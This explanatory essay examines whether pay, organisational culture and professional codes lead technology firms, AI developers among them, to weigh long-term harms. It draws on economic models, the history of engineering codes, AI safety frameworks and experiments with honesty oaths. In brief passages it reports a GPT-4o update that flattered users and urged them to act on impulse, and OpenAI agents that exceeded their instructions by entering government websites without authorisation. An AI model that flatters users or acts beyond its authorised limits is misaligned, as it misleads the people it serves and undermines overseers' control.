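# Incentives, culture and professional norms in technology firms: do they make companies weigh long-term harms?

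## What is asked of technology firms, and what would count as a change in behaviour

A technology company that has finished a product may have to choose between releasing it on schedule and delaying it to test for a harm that might take years to appear and would fall mostly on people outside the company. Researchers in economics, psychology, management and engineering ethics have studied whether companies ever choose to delay, and what leads them to do so. Most of this work concerns how companies reward people, their internal culture, and the standards of their employees' professions.

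In April 2025, OpenAI faced a similar decision about whether to release an update to GPT-4o, the AI model that then ran its chatbot, ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that automated tests looked good and the small group of users who tried the update liked it, but some of the company's expert testers thought the model felt slightly off. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, the tendency of a chatbot to flatter its users and agree with them, and its research on emotional reliance was not yet part of the release process. The company weighed the testers' unease against the users' approval and went ahead. The updated model validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing it on 28 April, three days after completing the rollout, and described the launch as "the wrong call".

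That failure came to light over a weekend, but other effects of the same kind of product may be slower to appear. In October 2026 eight US states sued OpenAI. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the states cite the sycophancy of some models as evidence that the company worked to build dependence in its users. These claims are still allegations, but dependence that builds up over years would be a clear case of long-term harm, meaning damage that appears well after the decision that caused it, often to people outside the firm.

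Economists call the part that falls on outsiders an externality, a cost of a firm's activity that others bear. The traditional example is pollution. As Helbling (2010), in *What Are Externalities?*, explains, a polluter counts its own costs of production and leaves out the neighbours' medical bills, so its private costs are lower than the costs to society and it produces too much. The same arithmetic applies to a release date. Suppose a delay costs a company $20 million and costs nobody else anything, while the extra tests would prevent $100 million of harm. Suppose also that only $5 million of that harm would ever come back to the company, as lawsuits or lost customers. Society gains $80 million from the delay and the company loses $15 million. Time makes the company's side of the sum worse: at a discount rate of 8% a year, $5 million due in ten years is worth about $2.3 million today. (The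 figures are invented.)

Some well-known remedies come from outside the firm. The British economist Arthur Pigou suggested in 1920 that governments tax polluters by the amount of harm they cause. Ronald Coase pointed out in 1960 that the polluter and the neighbours could also strike a bargain, but according to Helbling this requires clear property rights, low negotiating costs, and no important facts known to only one side. Long-term harm from a new product meets almost none of these conditions, since the people who will suffer it usually do not know that they will. A tax is hard to set for the same reason.

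Dario Amodei runs Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he argued that whether people lose control of an AI system depends in part on whether its developers are "willing (or required)" to hold it back when something looks wrong. The requirement comes from regulation, while incentives, culture and professional norms mainly affect developers' willingness.

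### Three ways to influence the decision

Incentives are the rewards and penalties that a decision brings to the people who make it, such as bonuses, shares, promotion, and the risk of dismissal or a lawsuit. A product manager whose bonus depends on the launch date loses money if she delays the launch. If the company paid her in shares that she could not sell for five years, or cut her bonus after a safety failure, she would bear some of the later cost. The five-year wait makes no difference for harm that never costs the company anything, because such harm will not lower the share price.

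Organisational culture is the shared assumptions and habits that shape what people do without being told, and it need not appear in a rulebook or a pay contract. In a case like OpenAI's in 2025, it would affect whether a tester mentions a vague unease, and whether the person running the launch meeting treats it as information or as fussiness. It also affects whether colleagues see a postponed launch as ordinary care or as somebody's failure.

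A professional norm is a standard that members of an occupation hold each other to, whoever employs them. A code of ethics is a written set of such standards, issued by a professional body or a company. Luegenbiehl and Davis (1992), in *Engineering Codes of Ethics*, explain how a norm could change a decision that the employer controls. An employer may want an engineer to do something profitable that puts other people at risk. If she objects on personal grounds, the employer can replace her with someone who has no such qualms, and may reasonably treat her conscience as a defect in her work. If every competent engineer would refuse, the employer gains nothing by replacing her, and she can refuse "as an engineer". Luegenbiehl and Davis accept that this argument holds only if engineers in general already follow the code. If they don't, the engineer has only her private judgment to rely on.

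### From engineering codes to AI safety policies

In 1877, Gabriel Leverich, secretary of the American Society of Civil Engineers, proposed a resolution declaring it unprofessional for engineers to continue with a job after their employers had overruled them on matters of serious risk to life and property. The society's board rejected it. According to Hoke (2007), the society's general counsel, the board members thought that professional conduct was a matter of personal honour and that no respectable engineer needed the instruction.

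Engineering codes came a generation later and dealt with other things. The American Institute of Electrical Engineers adopted one in 1912 that made the interest of the client or employer the engineer's first professional obligation. Luegenbiehl and Davis describe the engineer's duty to the public under that code as mainly a duty to inform. By 1915 every major engineering organisation in the United States had a code. The civil engineers' 1914 code had six rules, on matters such as undercutting a rival's fees and boastful advertising, and none on the public. Hoke (2011) compares it to a statement of business etiquette. Some of the rules mainly protected engineers from competition, and the society removed two of them in the 1970s to comply with a federal antitrust decree. The society's board did not adopt the duty to "hold paramount the safety, health, and welfare of the public" until 1976,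 99 years after Leverich's proposal. Even then, enforcement was weak. Engineering societies rarely expelled or censured anyone under their codes, and most American engineers had no licence that could be revoked.

Computing also has a professional code of ethics, which the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional society, revised in 2018. By then companies had begun to write their own statements. Google put the motto "Don't Be Evil" in the prospectus for its 2004 share offering, though the motto was not legally binding, as ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) notes. Around 2018 Google and other technology companies published principles for AI, mostly short lists of aims such as fairness and safety.

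From 2023, AI companies went further and published frontier safety frameworks, policies that set out which dangerous abilities they test their models for and what they will do if they find them. OpenAI adopted its Preparedness Framework that year, and at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 it joined other companies in pledging to publish such documents. Anthropic also has a framework, as does Google DeepMind, which develops the Gemini models.

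A framework of this kind is much more specific than a motto, so staff can check whether their company is following it, as some of OpenAI's staff soon did. The company's first big occasion to apply its Preparedness Framework was the original GPT-4o, in May 2024. The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly "squeezed" through safety testing for GPT-4 Omni*, relaying a Washington Post investigation, reports that members of the safety team felt pressed to finish the tests in a week to meet a launch date that the leadership had already set. Invitations to the launch party had gone out before testing began. The employees objected to a procedure that could hardly have changed the date. According to the Sun Journal, the staff expected the model to pass, so the episode is not evidence that OpenAI released something it believed dangerous.

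### Five levels at which behaviour can change

OpenAI in 2024 had a published policy, a testing procedure and a launch date, and they did not all point the same way. A claim that some incentive or code "works" is therefore hard to assess until one knows what changed. There are five possibilities:

1. What people say. This covers survey answers, published principles and executives' promises.
2. What they choose in a hypothetical case. An engineer reads about an invented product with a possible defect and marks whether she would approve it.
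3. What they do on record. Launch dates, recalls, research budgets and resignations all leave traces that an outsider can check.
4. What the firm's procedures require: whose approval a release needs, and which test results stop it.
5. How much harm occurs.

The first two require little of the speaker. ABC News' *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* (2026) reports that when Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026, Amodei promised that the company would take as long as necessary to train and release its systems. A promise like this is a change in what people say, though a company may have to answer for it later. The main charge in the eight states' suits against OpenAI, for example, is that the company made unfounded claims of safety.

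Anthropic changed its conduct within two weeks, or had already begun to. It had delayed pretraining of its next model, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) wrongly applies the six weeks to a model's release. The passage of Amodei's essay reproduced in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) is about pretraining. The company had separately paused the general release of new models until it could improve the software that detects misuse.

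Amodei called such delays costly, which is plausible in a race where American rivals are rarely more than a few months apart. But *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Anthropic's shares jumped on the news. A delay that investors welcome may still reduce harm, but it is weaker evidence that a company will put other people's safety ahead of its own interests. Sarah Kreps, a political scientist at Cornell University, told ABC News that the real test of Anthropic's public commitments will come if the public benefit becomes costly.

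Procedures matter because they can outlast the people and the mood that produced them. After the sycophancy episode, OpenAI promised to treat problems such as deception and unreliability as grounds for blocking a launch, even if the only evidence is testers' impressions and the user data look good. If that rule had been in force in April 2025, the testers' doubts would have counted for more. But a written requirement can fail in practice, as the compressed tests of 2024 suggest, so a new procedure is best judged alongside what the firm then does. The effect on harm matters most, but there is the least evidence about it.

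### Why some evidence is stronger

Suppose a company puts its engineers through an ethics course and they then report, in a questionnaire, that they are more willing to raise concerns. These self-reports may be sincere but wrong, or the engineers may have learned which answer the company wants, and the questionnaire data would not reveal either problem.

Comparing companies instead of asking people can introduce selection bias, because a group's members may differ from everyone else in ways that led them to join it. Anthropic's seven founders left OpenAI to build a company that gave clearer priority to safety. If a survey found Anthropic's staff more cautious than another firm's, that might be because cautious people applied to work there, not because the company's culture changed them. Selection also affects which cases outsiders hear about. Companies announce delays that reflect well on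 them, and the employees who agree to interviews seldom represent the whole workforce.

A change in behaviour can also be credited to the wrong cause, a problem known as confounding. In September 2026 OpenAI held back a model named GPT-6.1 Astra, which had become more persistent at finishing tasks, because it "didn't quite meet the bar" on unauthorised behaviour. OpenAI had made the opposite choice in April 2025. The procedure it adopted in between may explain the change, but a single case cannot separate the effect of that procedure from other possible causes. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) mentions three. OpenAI had recently disclosed that its AI agents had exceeded their instructions, in some cases by entering government websites without authorisation. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had joined other industry leaders in calling for a slowdown. AI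 executives were also due to meet President Trump the next day.

A randomised experiment can show what causes a change in behaviour. If a researcher decides by lottery which engineers read a code of ethics before making a choice, the two groups differ only by chance and by the code. But companies rarely let anyone assign pay schemes or launch decisions by lottery, so experiments tend to measure statements, hypothetical choices or small sums of money, which are further removed from the decisions that matter.

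Natural experiments can partly show what causes firms to change their behaviour. These are rule changes or near-chance events that let researchers compare otherwise similar people or firms. One example is a shareholder vote on whether to tie executives' pay to long-term results. Companies where such a proposal wins 90% of the vote probably differ in many ways from those where it wins 10%, but companies where it narrowly passes with 50.5% are likely to be much like those where it narrowly fails with 49.5%. If these two similar groups then behave differently, the vote is a good candidate for the cause. The method fails if managers can influence which way a close vote goes, and strictly its results apply only to firms where the vote was close. Its great strength is that it uses real outcomes from company records.

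None of these designs works well for rare disasters. If an industry has a hundred plants, each with a one-in-a-thousand chance of a major accident every year, the chance of seeing no accident in ten years is about 37%. A reform that halves the risk raises that chance to about 61%. Ten years without an accident is therefore only weak evidence that the reform worked, and a single accident is only weak evidence that it failed. Researchers often count smaller events instead, such as minor injuries or near misses, but this helps only if they have the same causes as major accidents. For a new kind of product, such as an AI agent that acts on its own, nobody knows the initial accident rate either.

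## What economic theory predicts about pay, competition and norms

Economists have built small mathematical models of most of the pressures on a release decision. Such a model can't establish how real companies behave, because its author chooses the assumptions, but it can show what would have to be true for a given pressure to matter. One of the surprising results is that a company may get safer work by paying less for fast work.

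### Rewarding speed when safety is hard to measure

When employees have several duties and their employer rewards one of them on measured results, they shift effort away from duties that are hard to measure. This result, known as the multitask problem, comes from Holmstrom and Milgrom's *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991). One of their examples was a proposal to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Opponents feared that teachers would neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing in favour of the basic skills that the tests cover. Factories that pay by the piece run a similar risk, since workers may produce more goods of lower quality or take poor care of the machines.

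A simplified version with two tasks shows how it works. An engineer divides her effort between getting a product out quickly (a) and making it safe (b). Each unit of speed effort brings her a reward α and each unit of safety effort a reward β. The rewards include anything she values, so α might be a launch bonus while β is mostly pride in careful work. Her payoff is

αa + βb − (a² + b²)/2 − kab

The squared terms mean that each extra unit of effort on a task costs her more than the one before. The number k measures how far the two tasks compete. If it is positive, effort on one makes effort on the other more costly. She does best when the last unit of effort on each task costs exactly what it brings in, which means α = a + kb and β = b + ka. Solving the two equations gives

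a = (α − kβ)/(1 − k²) and b = (β − kα)/(1 − k²)

The reward for speed enters the formula for safety with a minus sign. With k = 0.5, the results are:

| Reward for speed (α) | Reward for safety (β) | Speed effort (a) | Safety effort (b) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 1.8 | 1 | 1.73 | 0.13 |
| 1.8 | 1.4 | 1.47 | 0.67 |

When the company raises the reward for speed to 1.8, the engineer works harder overall, but her safety effort falls by four-fifths, even though the reward for safety is unchanged. At a speed reward of 2, she would stop safety work altogether. Raising β, the reward for safety, to 1.4 restores her safety effort to its original 0.67. A safety bonus could do this, and so could a professional norm strong enough to make her ashamed of neglecting safety.

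A company can pay a bonus for safety only if it can measure safety. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that if it can't, the only way to encourage safety through pay is to reward the work it can measure, such as speed, less. Suppose a unit of speed is worth 1.8 to the company and a unit of safety 1.6, and the company can measure speed perfectly and safety not at all. The best reward for speed is then 1.8 − 0.5 × 1.6 = 1, far less than speed is worth. In some cases the best contract is a flat salary with no bonus. This result assumes that people will do a certain amount of work, and do it as the employer prefers, without extra pay. Holmstrom and Milgrom offered it to explain why so many jobs pay fixed wages.

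In this example, safety is worth 1.6 to the company. If all the harm fell on outsiders, safety would be worth nothing to the company, which would then do best to set the reward for speed at the full 1.8. A company with no stake in the harm therefore has no reason to adopt weak bonuses, which are a remedy for companies that want safe products but can't measure safety.

Employers in the model have tools besides pay. They can split the work, giving one person the measurable tasks with strong bonuses and another the hard-to-measure tasks with weak bonuses. A separate safety team on flat salaries would be an example. But Holmstrom and Milgrom caution that some tasks cannot be separated, since a production worker may always be able to trade attention to detail for speed. Employers can also restrict what employees may do, which is most useful where performance is hard to measure. An example would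 be a rule that no product ships before its tests are complete.

All of this assumes that speed and safety compete, which isn't always true. Automated tests may catch faults early and spare engineers weeks of repairs, in which case k is negative and a reward for speed increases safety effort too. (With k = −0.5, raising α from 1 to 1.8 lifts b from 2 to 2.53.) Ordinary software bugs may well fit this case, because they soon slow down the people who made them, but a harm that appears ten years later will not slow anyone down before the launch.

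Holmstrom and Milgrom also found that strong rewards for current output do less damage when the worker owns the long-term value of the business. In the fast-food chains they cited, franchisees owned their restaurants' long-term returns and kept at least 90% of sales after royalties. Managers of otherwise similar company-owned restaurants typically received no explicit bonus on sales or profit. This pattern fits the model, but it doesn't test anything about safety. It also suggests paying executives in shares as a remedy, since that makes them owners.

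### Why share prices can shorten managers' horizons

Managers who own shares may still sacrifice long-run value to improve results that are visible now, a problem known as managerial myopia. Many economists used to dismiss this worry. Michael Jensen, a finance scholar, argued in 1986 that managers who care about the share price will avoid short-sighted decisions, because investors will recognise them and mark the shares down. Stein (1989), in *Efficient Capital Markets, Inefficient Firms*, showed that managers may act short-sightedly even when investors are not fooled.

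Suppose investors believe that every company boosts its annual profit by $5 million in ways that reduce later profits. When a company reports $105 million, they conclude that the true figure is $100 million. A manager who doesn't boost profit and reports $100 million will look as if she earned $95 million. So she boosts it too, which makes the investors' belief correct. Investors aren't fooled, and every company is worse off than if none had done this. Stein compares this to the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player's best move leaves both worse off than if they had cooperated.

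The size of the effect depends on how much the manager cares about today's share price, and on how far investors treat this year's profit as a guide to later ones. In Stein's model she plans to sell a fraction π of her shares now and keep the rest. Investors require a return r, and they give the latest profit a weight w in their forecasts. She then approves a project only if its return is at least h, where

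1 + h = [(1 + r)/(1 − π)] × [1 + πw/r]

If she sells nothing, h equals r and she makes the right choices. Suppose, using invented numbers, that r is 10%, she sells 5% of her shares and w is 0.2. Then h is about 27%, and she turns down projects that return between 10% and 27%. The fraction π can also stand for the chance of a takeover or a company's need to raise money by issuing new shares.

The formula applies only to spending that outsiders can't tell apart from ordinary running costs. Investors can see a new factory in the accounts, so managers have little reason to cut it. Stein's examples of less visible investments are extra staff time for clients and low prices that win customers for the future. Months of extra safety testing would probably count too, because to outsiders they look like higher costs and later revenue.

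Stein expected young companies to feel less of this pressure, since current profits reveal little about a firm whose main product doesn't exist yet. A money manager joked to him that analysts of high-tech start-ups don't worry about current earnings until they turn positive. Aghion and Stein (2008) later treated a firm's choice between growth and profit margins as a multitask problem, in which investors can shift their emphasis from one to the other.

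Jensen also argued that pressure from the stock market stops managers from spending shareholders' money on projects that mainly please the managers themselves. Stein accepted that it can, but doubted that it removes only bad projects, given how little outsiders can see. The evidence at the time couldn't settle the matter. Share prices tended to rise when companies announced new investments, which Jensen took as a sign that managers had no reason to underinvest. But if managers approve only projects that return 27% or more, each announcement is very good news, so prices would rise even if short-term pressure made managers underinvest.

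Company accounts don't help much either, because the investments most at risk don't show up in them. The closest Stein comes to direct evidence is the case of Analog Devices, a semiconductor maker that began financing small technology firms through a subsidiary in 1980. The small firms' losses stayed out of Analog's income statement until the accounting rules changed in 1985. The subsidiary's new investments fell from $9.7 million in 1984 to $4.5 million in 1986, while Analog's spending on its own research kept growing quickly. The model predicts this pattern, but this is only one company, and many other things could have changed in those two years.

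### Harm larger than the company

Managers who hold their shares for longer have more reason to care about the company's future value, but that value can't fall below zero, however much damage the company does. In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) analyzed people and firms that can't pay for all the harm they might cause. A person with $30,000 will treat an accident that costs other people $100,000 the same as one that costs them $30,000, since he loses everything he has either way.

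When a technology carries catastrophic risks, the company's expected loss can be far smaller than society's. Suppose a company worth $10 billion has a product with a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion of harm. Society's expected loss is 1% of $1 trillion, or $10 billion. The company can lose only what it has, so its expected loss is 1% of $10 billion, or $100 million. Even if the courts work perfectly and every victim sues, the company bears one hundredth of the expected loss it creates.

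Now suppose that $80 million of extra testing would cut the chance of disaster to 0.5%, reducing society's expected losses by $5 billion. Whether the company pays for the tests depends on the legal rule. Under strict liability, a company must pay whenever it causes harm, so testing lowers its expected loss from $100 million to $50 million. The company doesn't test, because the tests cost $80 million and save it only $50 million. Under a negligence rule, a company pays only if it took less care than the law required. If the law requires the tests, testing removes the company's entire $100 million of expected liability, so it tests. Shavell found more generally that negligence preserves the motive for care better than strict liability when the injurer has limited assets.

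Even so, the company would refuse any precaution that cost more than $100 million under either rule. Negligence also requires a court to know what due care would have been, which is difficult for a new product unless the profession already has an accepted standard. And a company that has taken due care can keep selling a product with a 0.5% chance of catastrophe at no legal risk.

Insurance could in principle fill the gap, but the company has little reason to buy it. A fair premium for full cover would be $10 billion, the company's entire value, and 99% of it would pay for losses that the company would otherwise leave to the victims. If the government made cover compulsory, the company would have to count the full expected harm before going ahead, but it might also become less careful. Shavell imagines an electricity company with $200 million of assets and a $1 billion policy on a nuclear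 plant. If the insurer can't observe how well the company trains its operators, the company may save money on training because the insurer bears the loss.

Shavell finds a weakness in each of the other remedies he considers. Minimum asset requirements keep out some firms that could pay for the expected harm and would take tolerable care. Safety regulation is only as good as the regulator's understanding of the technology. The threat of prison can deter people who have too little money for the risk of losing it to deter them, but imprisonment is costly for society.

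### What close rivals do to caution

In Shavell's model a company loses only money, but a large enough catastrophe would also harm its owners and staff, which might make them more careful. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, assume that every developer would suffer fully from an AI disaster, and find that competition can still remove most of their caution.

"Racing to the Precipice" models several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI system. Each team has some capability and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, capability minus safety, finishes first. Its system works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins and its system works, and 0 if anyone causes a disaster. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team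 doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

When all the teams know each other's capabilities, the outcome depends on the gap, Δ, between the leader and the second team. If the leader chooses safety level s, the second team can overtake it by choosing a level just below s − Δ, for an expected payoff of about s − Δ. If the second team stays behind, its expected payoff is (1 − e)s. It therefore gains by overtaking whenever s is above Δ/e, so the leader can't choose a higher level than that without giving the second team a reason to overtake. With a gap of 0.3 and full enmity (e = 1), the leader's safety level is 0.3 and the chance of disaster is 70%. If the second team closes the gap to 0.1, the chance of disaster rises to 90%, even though no team has become more reckless by temperament. Halving the enmity would double the leader's safety level.

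In this model, a cautious organisational culture at one firm can lower or raise the chance of disaster, depending on its competitors. Suppose the leader is 0.2 ahead, enmity is full, and its staff refuse to go below a safety level of 0.9. If it has only one rival, that rival wins by choosing a level just under 0.7. The chance of disaster falls from 80% to about 30%, because the rival has less need to skimp on safety. If there is also a third team, 0.1 behind the second, those two compete with each other. The second team then wins with a safety level of 0.1, and the chance of disaster is 90%, higher than if the leader had been willing to lower its own safety level. A firm in the leader's position can therefore argue that it does more good by compromising on safety to stay ahead, and AI companies have appealed to competition in much this way.

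More teams usually mean a higher risk of disaster. If the teams know nobody's capability, including their own, and capability varies over the same range as safety, the chance of disaster at full enmity is 50% with two teams and 80% with five. Information raises the risk to 67% and 83% when every team knows everyone's capability. A team that doesn't know whether it is narrowly ahead or behind has less to gain from cutting safety slightly.

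These percentages are not forecasts, because the model assumes that there is one race with one winner, that safety precautions always slow development, and that no customer, investor or regulator prefers a careful developer. Armstrong and colleagues also left out differences in enmity between teams and uncertainty about how safe each project is. The basic logic still applies wherever being first is very valuable and rivals are close.

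A professional norm has one advantage over a company's culture: it also applies to the company's rivals. If engineers at every firm refused to work below a certain level of safety, no firm could get ahead by going below it. Luegenbiehl and Davis made the same point about individual engineers.

### When a penalty weakens a norm

In the example of the engineer, a bonus for safety and a norm of safe work simply add up to β, but real people may not combine them this way. Gneezy and Rustichini (2000), in *A Fine is a Price*, studied ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, where some parents collected their children late and a teacher had to wait with them. After four weeks of observation, six centres chosen at random introduced a fine of 10 shekels, a little under $3, for a delay of ten minutes or more. The other four served as a comparison.

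Late pickups at the six centres rose from an average of 8 a week each to about 16 during the twelve weeks of the fine. The number did not fall when the centres dropped the fine, and in the last four weeks it was nearly 19. The comparison group averaged 10 late pickups a week at the start and about 8 at the end.

Gneezy and Rustichini give two explanations and say they can't tell from their data which is right. Parents may at first have avoided being late more often because they didn't know what the centre would do to people who were often late, and the small fine may have shown them that nothing worse was likely to happen. Alternatively, parents may have seen the teacher's patience as a kindness that they shouldn't abuse, until the fine made it seem like a service they could buy. The second explanation is an example of crowding out, in which a reward or penalty weakens people's other reasons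 for behaving well.

If the first explanation is right, a token penalty for breaking safety rules would do harm by showing employees that management isn't serious, and a credible threat of dismissal might undo the damage. If the second is right, putting any price on breaking the rules could change how people see their duty to follow them. Gneezy and Rustichini also describe an experiment in which students who earned a tenth of a shekel for each IQ test question they answered correctly did worse than students offered no payment per answer.

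Bénabou and Tirole (2006), in *Incentives and Prosocial Behavior*, offer a theory of why this might happen. People differ in how generous and how greedy they are, and they care about what their actions reveal about them, to others and to themselves. An engineer who reports a fault without being paid for it shows that she cares about safety. If the company pays $500 for each report, her colleagues can't tell whether she cares or wants the money. The payment gives her a financial reason to report but makes reporting weaker evidence that she cares, so it can reduce reporting overall. Bénabou and Tirole also show that the same incentives can support more than one social norm. Two companies with identical pay might therefore develop quite different norms, so that failing to report a fault is a disgrace at one while hardly anyone reports at the other.

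Crowding out could make a safety bonus reduce the engineer's safety effort. Suppose her original β of 1 came entirely from professional pride. After raising the speed reward to 1.8, the company adds a safety bonus of 0.4 to bring β up to 1.4. If the bonus halves her pride, β is only 0.9, and her safety effort falls from 0.13 to zero. The company would need a bonus of 0.9 to restore her safety effort to its level before the speed reward rose.

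Crowding out can happen, but how often it does is much less clear. *The Second Day-Care Center Study* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2005) repeated the design in ten centres and found that lateness rose again, most of all among families who had often been late before. But when the French town of Asnières-sur-Seine began to fine late parents at its 32 after-school centres in 2013, late pickups fell from about 159 a month to 96, according to *La construction d'une sanction* (Deschamps and Pénin, 2014). The town had consulted parents beforehand and explained the trouble lateness caused staff. Its fine rose with the length of the delay and the parents' income, and it could exclude a child in extreme cases. Because the town did all of this together, nobody can say which part worked.

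Gneezy and Rustichini thought that a large enough fine would have stopped the late parents. A fine that works as a price is what Pigou had in mind for externalities, so long as it equals the harm. The danger is a penalty too small to deter anyone but large enough to make people feel they have paid for the right to cause harm. Executives also differ from parents at a day-care centre, because they already expect to be paid for results and may have less of a norm to lose.

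### Predictions about real companies

The models lead to several predictions that evidence from real companies and professions could contradict:

- Higher rewards for speed should reduce care over safety, even where the company leaves its safety rewards alone. The reduction shouldn't appear in work where care also saves time.
- A bonus for good safety figures should improve whatever the figures count. Rare, large accidents may get no less likely, and could get more likely if preventing them competes for the same effort.
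- Executives whose pay depends on distant results should invest more in projects that pay off late. They should take no more trouble over harm that will never reach the share price, unless their contracts reward them for preventing it.
- A code of ethics or an oath should change decisions if it raises what people gain from acting safely, or what they lose by not doing so. A norm of fixed strength should give way once the reward for speed is high enough.
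- Small payments for safe conduct may achieve nothing, or backfire, among people who already act out of duty.
- A company's safety commitments should weaken as close rivals catch up, whatever its staff believe. They should last longer if the rivals have bound themselves to the same standard.

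## Experiments on codes of ethics, oaths and moral reminders

Codes of ethics, oaths and reminders of moral rules are easy to assign at random, so researchers have tested all three in randomised experiments. Most of these experiments measure whether people lie for money, because lying can be observed within minutes, while a long-term harm may take ten years to observe. They therefore provide only indirect evidence about long-term harm.

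### Showing developers a code

McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018), in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, tested the code of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM). They recruited 63 students from a third-year software engineering course and 105 American developers with at least five years' experience. All read that they had just joined a fictional company as lead developer. About half, chosen at random, also read that the company's culture rested on the ACM code, saw a short version of it and could open the full text. The others read only that the culture rested on strong ethical standards.

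Everyone then worked through 11 scenarios, choosing one of two actions or answering "unsure". Seven came from questions programmers had posted on an online forum, about topics such as collecting users' data or being honest with customers. The researchers adapted the other four from an earlier study of business students.

One scenario resembled the case of an engineer at Waymo, a self-driving car company, who took its software code home and then left to work for Uber. Participants could download data to a personal hard drive and keep working at home, or stay late at the office. Among the professionals, 84% chose to stay late both in the group that had seen the code of ethics (41 of 49) and in the group that hadn't (47 of 56).

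Another scenario resembled the Volkswagen emissions scandal. Software in some of the company's diesel cars reduced pollution only when it detected an inspection, and the excess pollution caused an estimated 59 early deaths in the United States. Volkswagen's software engineers had raised objections with their managers but had not gone to the authorities. Participants had to say whether they would build software to evade a test. Of the professionals, 21 of the 49 who had seen the code said they would (43%), compared with 21 of the 56 who hadn't (38%). Of the students, 5 of the 29 who had seen the code said they would (17%), compared with 7 of the 34 who hadn't (21%).

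McNamara and colleagues found no statistically significant difference in any of the 11 scenarios, for students or professionals. Although 100 of the 105 professionals said that ethical behaviour was probably or definitely important for success in an organisation, 42 were willing to build the cheating software.

A study of this size can easily miss a useful effect. For the professionals in the Volkswagen scenario, a rough 95% confidence interval for the effect of seeing the ACM code runs from 13 percentage points fewer people building the software to 24 points more. The code could therefore have stopped one developer in eight without the study detecting it. In the Waymo scenario, nearly everyone chose to stay late anyway, which left little room for improvement. The comparison group had also read that the company valued ethics, so the experiment measured only what the ACM code adds to such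 a statement.

Participants read the code once, shortly before answering, whereas an engineer who takes ethics courses and a licensing examination studies one for much longer. They also answered alone. No colleague would learn what they chose, and no professional body could punish them for it. Luegenbiehl and Davis's argument for codes depends on engineers being able to count on one another to refuse, which participants could not do. The experiment is decent evidence that reading a code does not by itself persuade many people, but it provides very little evidence about codes that a profession enforces.

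According to McNamara and colleagues, several earlier experiments outside software found that people made fewer unethical decisions when they had a code of ethics, while others found no effect.

The study by McNamara and colleagues did contain one hint of what might work. Of the 19 students who mentioned afterwards that they had recognised the Volkswagen story, none would build the software, while 12 of the other 44 would. McNamara and colleagues suggest that developers might choose better if they saw the connection between their own decisions and notorious cases. But knowledge of the story was not randomly assigned. The students who knew it may have already cared more about ethics, or may just have realised which answer the researchers hoped for.

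### Reminding people of moral rules

Many people who cheat know that it is wrong. According to the theory of self-concept maintenance, they cheat only as much as they can while still seeing themselves as honest. If so, a reminder about honesty should reduce cheating even if they learn nothing new from it.

Nina Mazar, On Amir and Dan Ariely published a famous test of this idea in 2008. Their 229 participants had four minutes to search grids of numbers for pairs that add up to 10. Two randomly chosen participants would receive $10 for each grid they reported solving. Some handed in their worksheets, so the researchers could check their answers. Others kept the worksheets and only wrote down a score, which allowed them to cheat. Before the task, each person tried to recall either the Ten Commandments or ten books from high school.

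Among participants who could cheat, those who had recalled books claimed to have solved 4.22 grids on average, and those who had recalled the Commandments claimed 2.77. Participants who couldn't cheat solved about 3.1, whichever list they had recalled. The reminder seemed to have eliminated cheating. By April 2018 the paper had more than 1,600 citations and had supported policy recommendations to President Obama.

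*Registered Replication Report on Mazar, Amir, and Ariely (2008)* (Verschuere, Meijer and colleagues, 2018) describes the first direct replication of the experiment, which involved 5,786 students in 25 laboratories. The original authors approved the procedure. In the main analysis, which covered 19 laboratories, students who could cheat claimed on average 0.11 more grids after recalling the Commandments than after recalling books. The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.09 fewer to 0.31 more. No laboratory found a clear reduction in cheating, and the reminder worked no better in laboratories with more religious students.

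These students may have cheated too little for the reminder to make much difference. Those who had recalled books claimed only 0.15 more grids when they could cheat than when they couldn't, a difference that could be due to chance. Verschuere and colleagues also compared the claims with the number of grids that experimenters could verify, as the original study had done. The two clearly differed, but the gap was larger among students who had recalled the Commandments (0.83 grids) than among those who had recalled books (0.56). The original result may have depended on something about its participants, who attended an elite university more than ten years earlier. There is no good evidence that recalling the Commandments works as a general method for making people honest.

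One paper reported that people fill in a form more honestly if they sign a declaration of honesty at the top instead of at the bottom. The journal later retracted the paper, so it offers no support for putting such declarations first.

### Which honesty oaths worked

An honesty oath adds a promise to a moral reminder. Fraudulent research and failed replications had made many researchers doubt that such oaths work before Zickfeld, Ścigała and colleagues (2024) began their study, *I Solemnly Swear I'm Up To Good*. A meta-analysis of 124 results had found an average benefit of 0.27 standard deviations, but correcting for the tendency to publish mainly positive findings reduced it to as little as 0.14.

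Zickfeld and colleagues tested 21 oaths on 21,506 adults in Britain and the United States. The researchers had proposed 98 ideas and chosen 20 by vote, and they added a plain oath for comparison. They randomly assigned each participant one oath or none. Participants earned money by sorting even and odd numbers in a timed task, then reported their own income. The researchers took 35% of the reported income as a tax and gave it to the Red Cross, so participants who reported less kept more.

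The table shows results for the group without an oath, the plain oath and six of the other oaths, most of which added a statement to the plain promise.

| Oath | Average share of income reported | People who under-reported |
|---|---|---|
| No oath | 82.3% | 31.3% |
| Plain promise to give honest information | 85.0% | 27.5% |
| Promise to report income from the sorting task honestly | 89.7% | 18.5% |
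| Adds that misreporting is forbidden | 89.4% | 21.5% |
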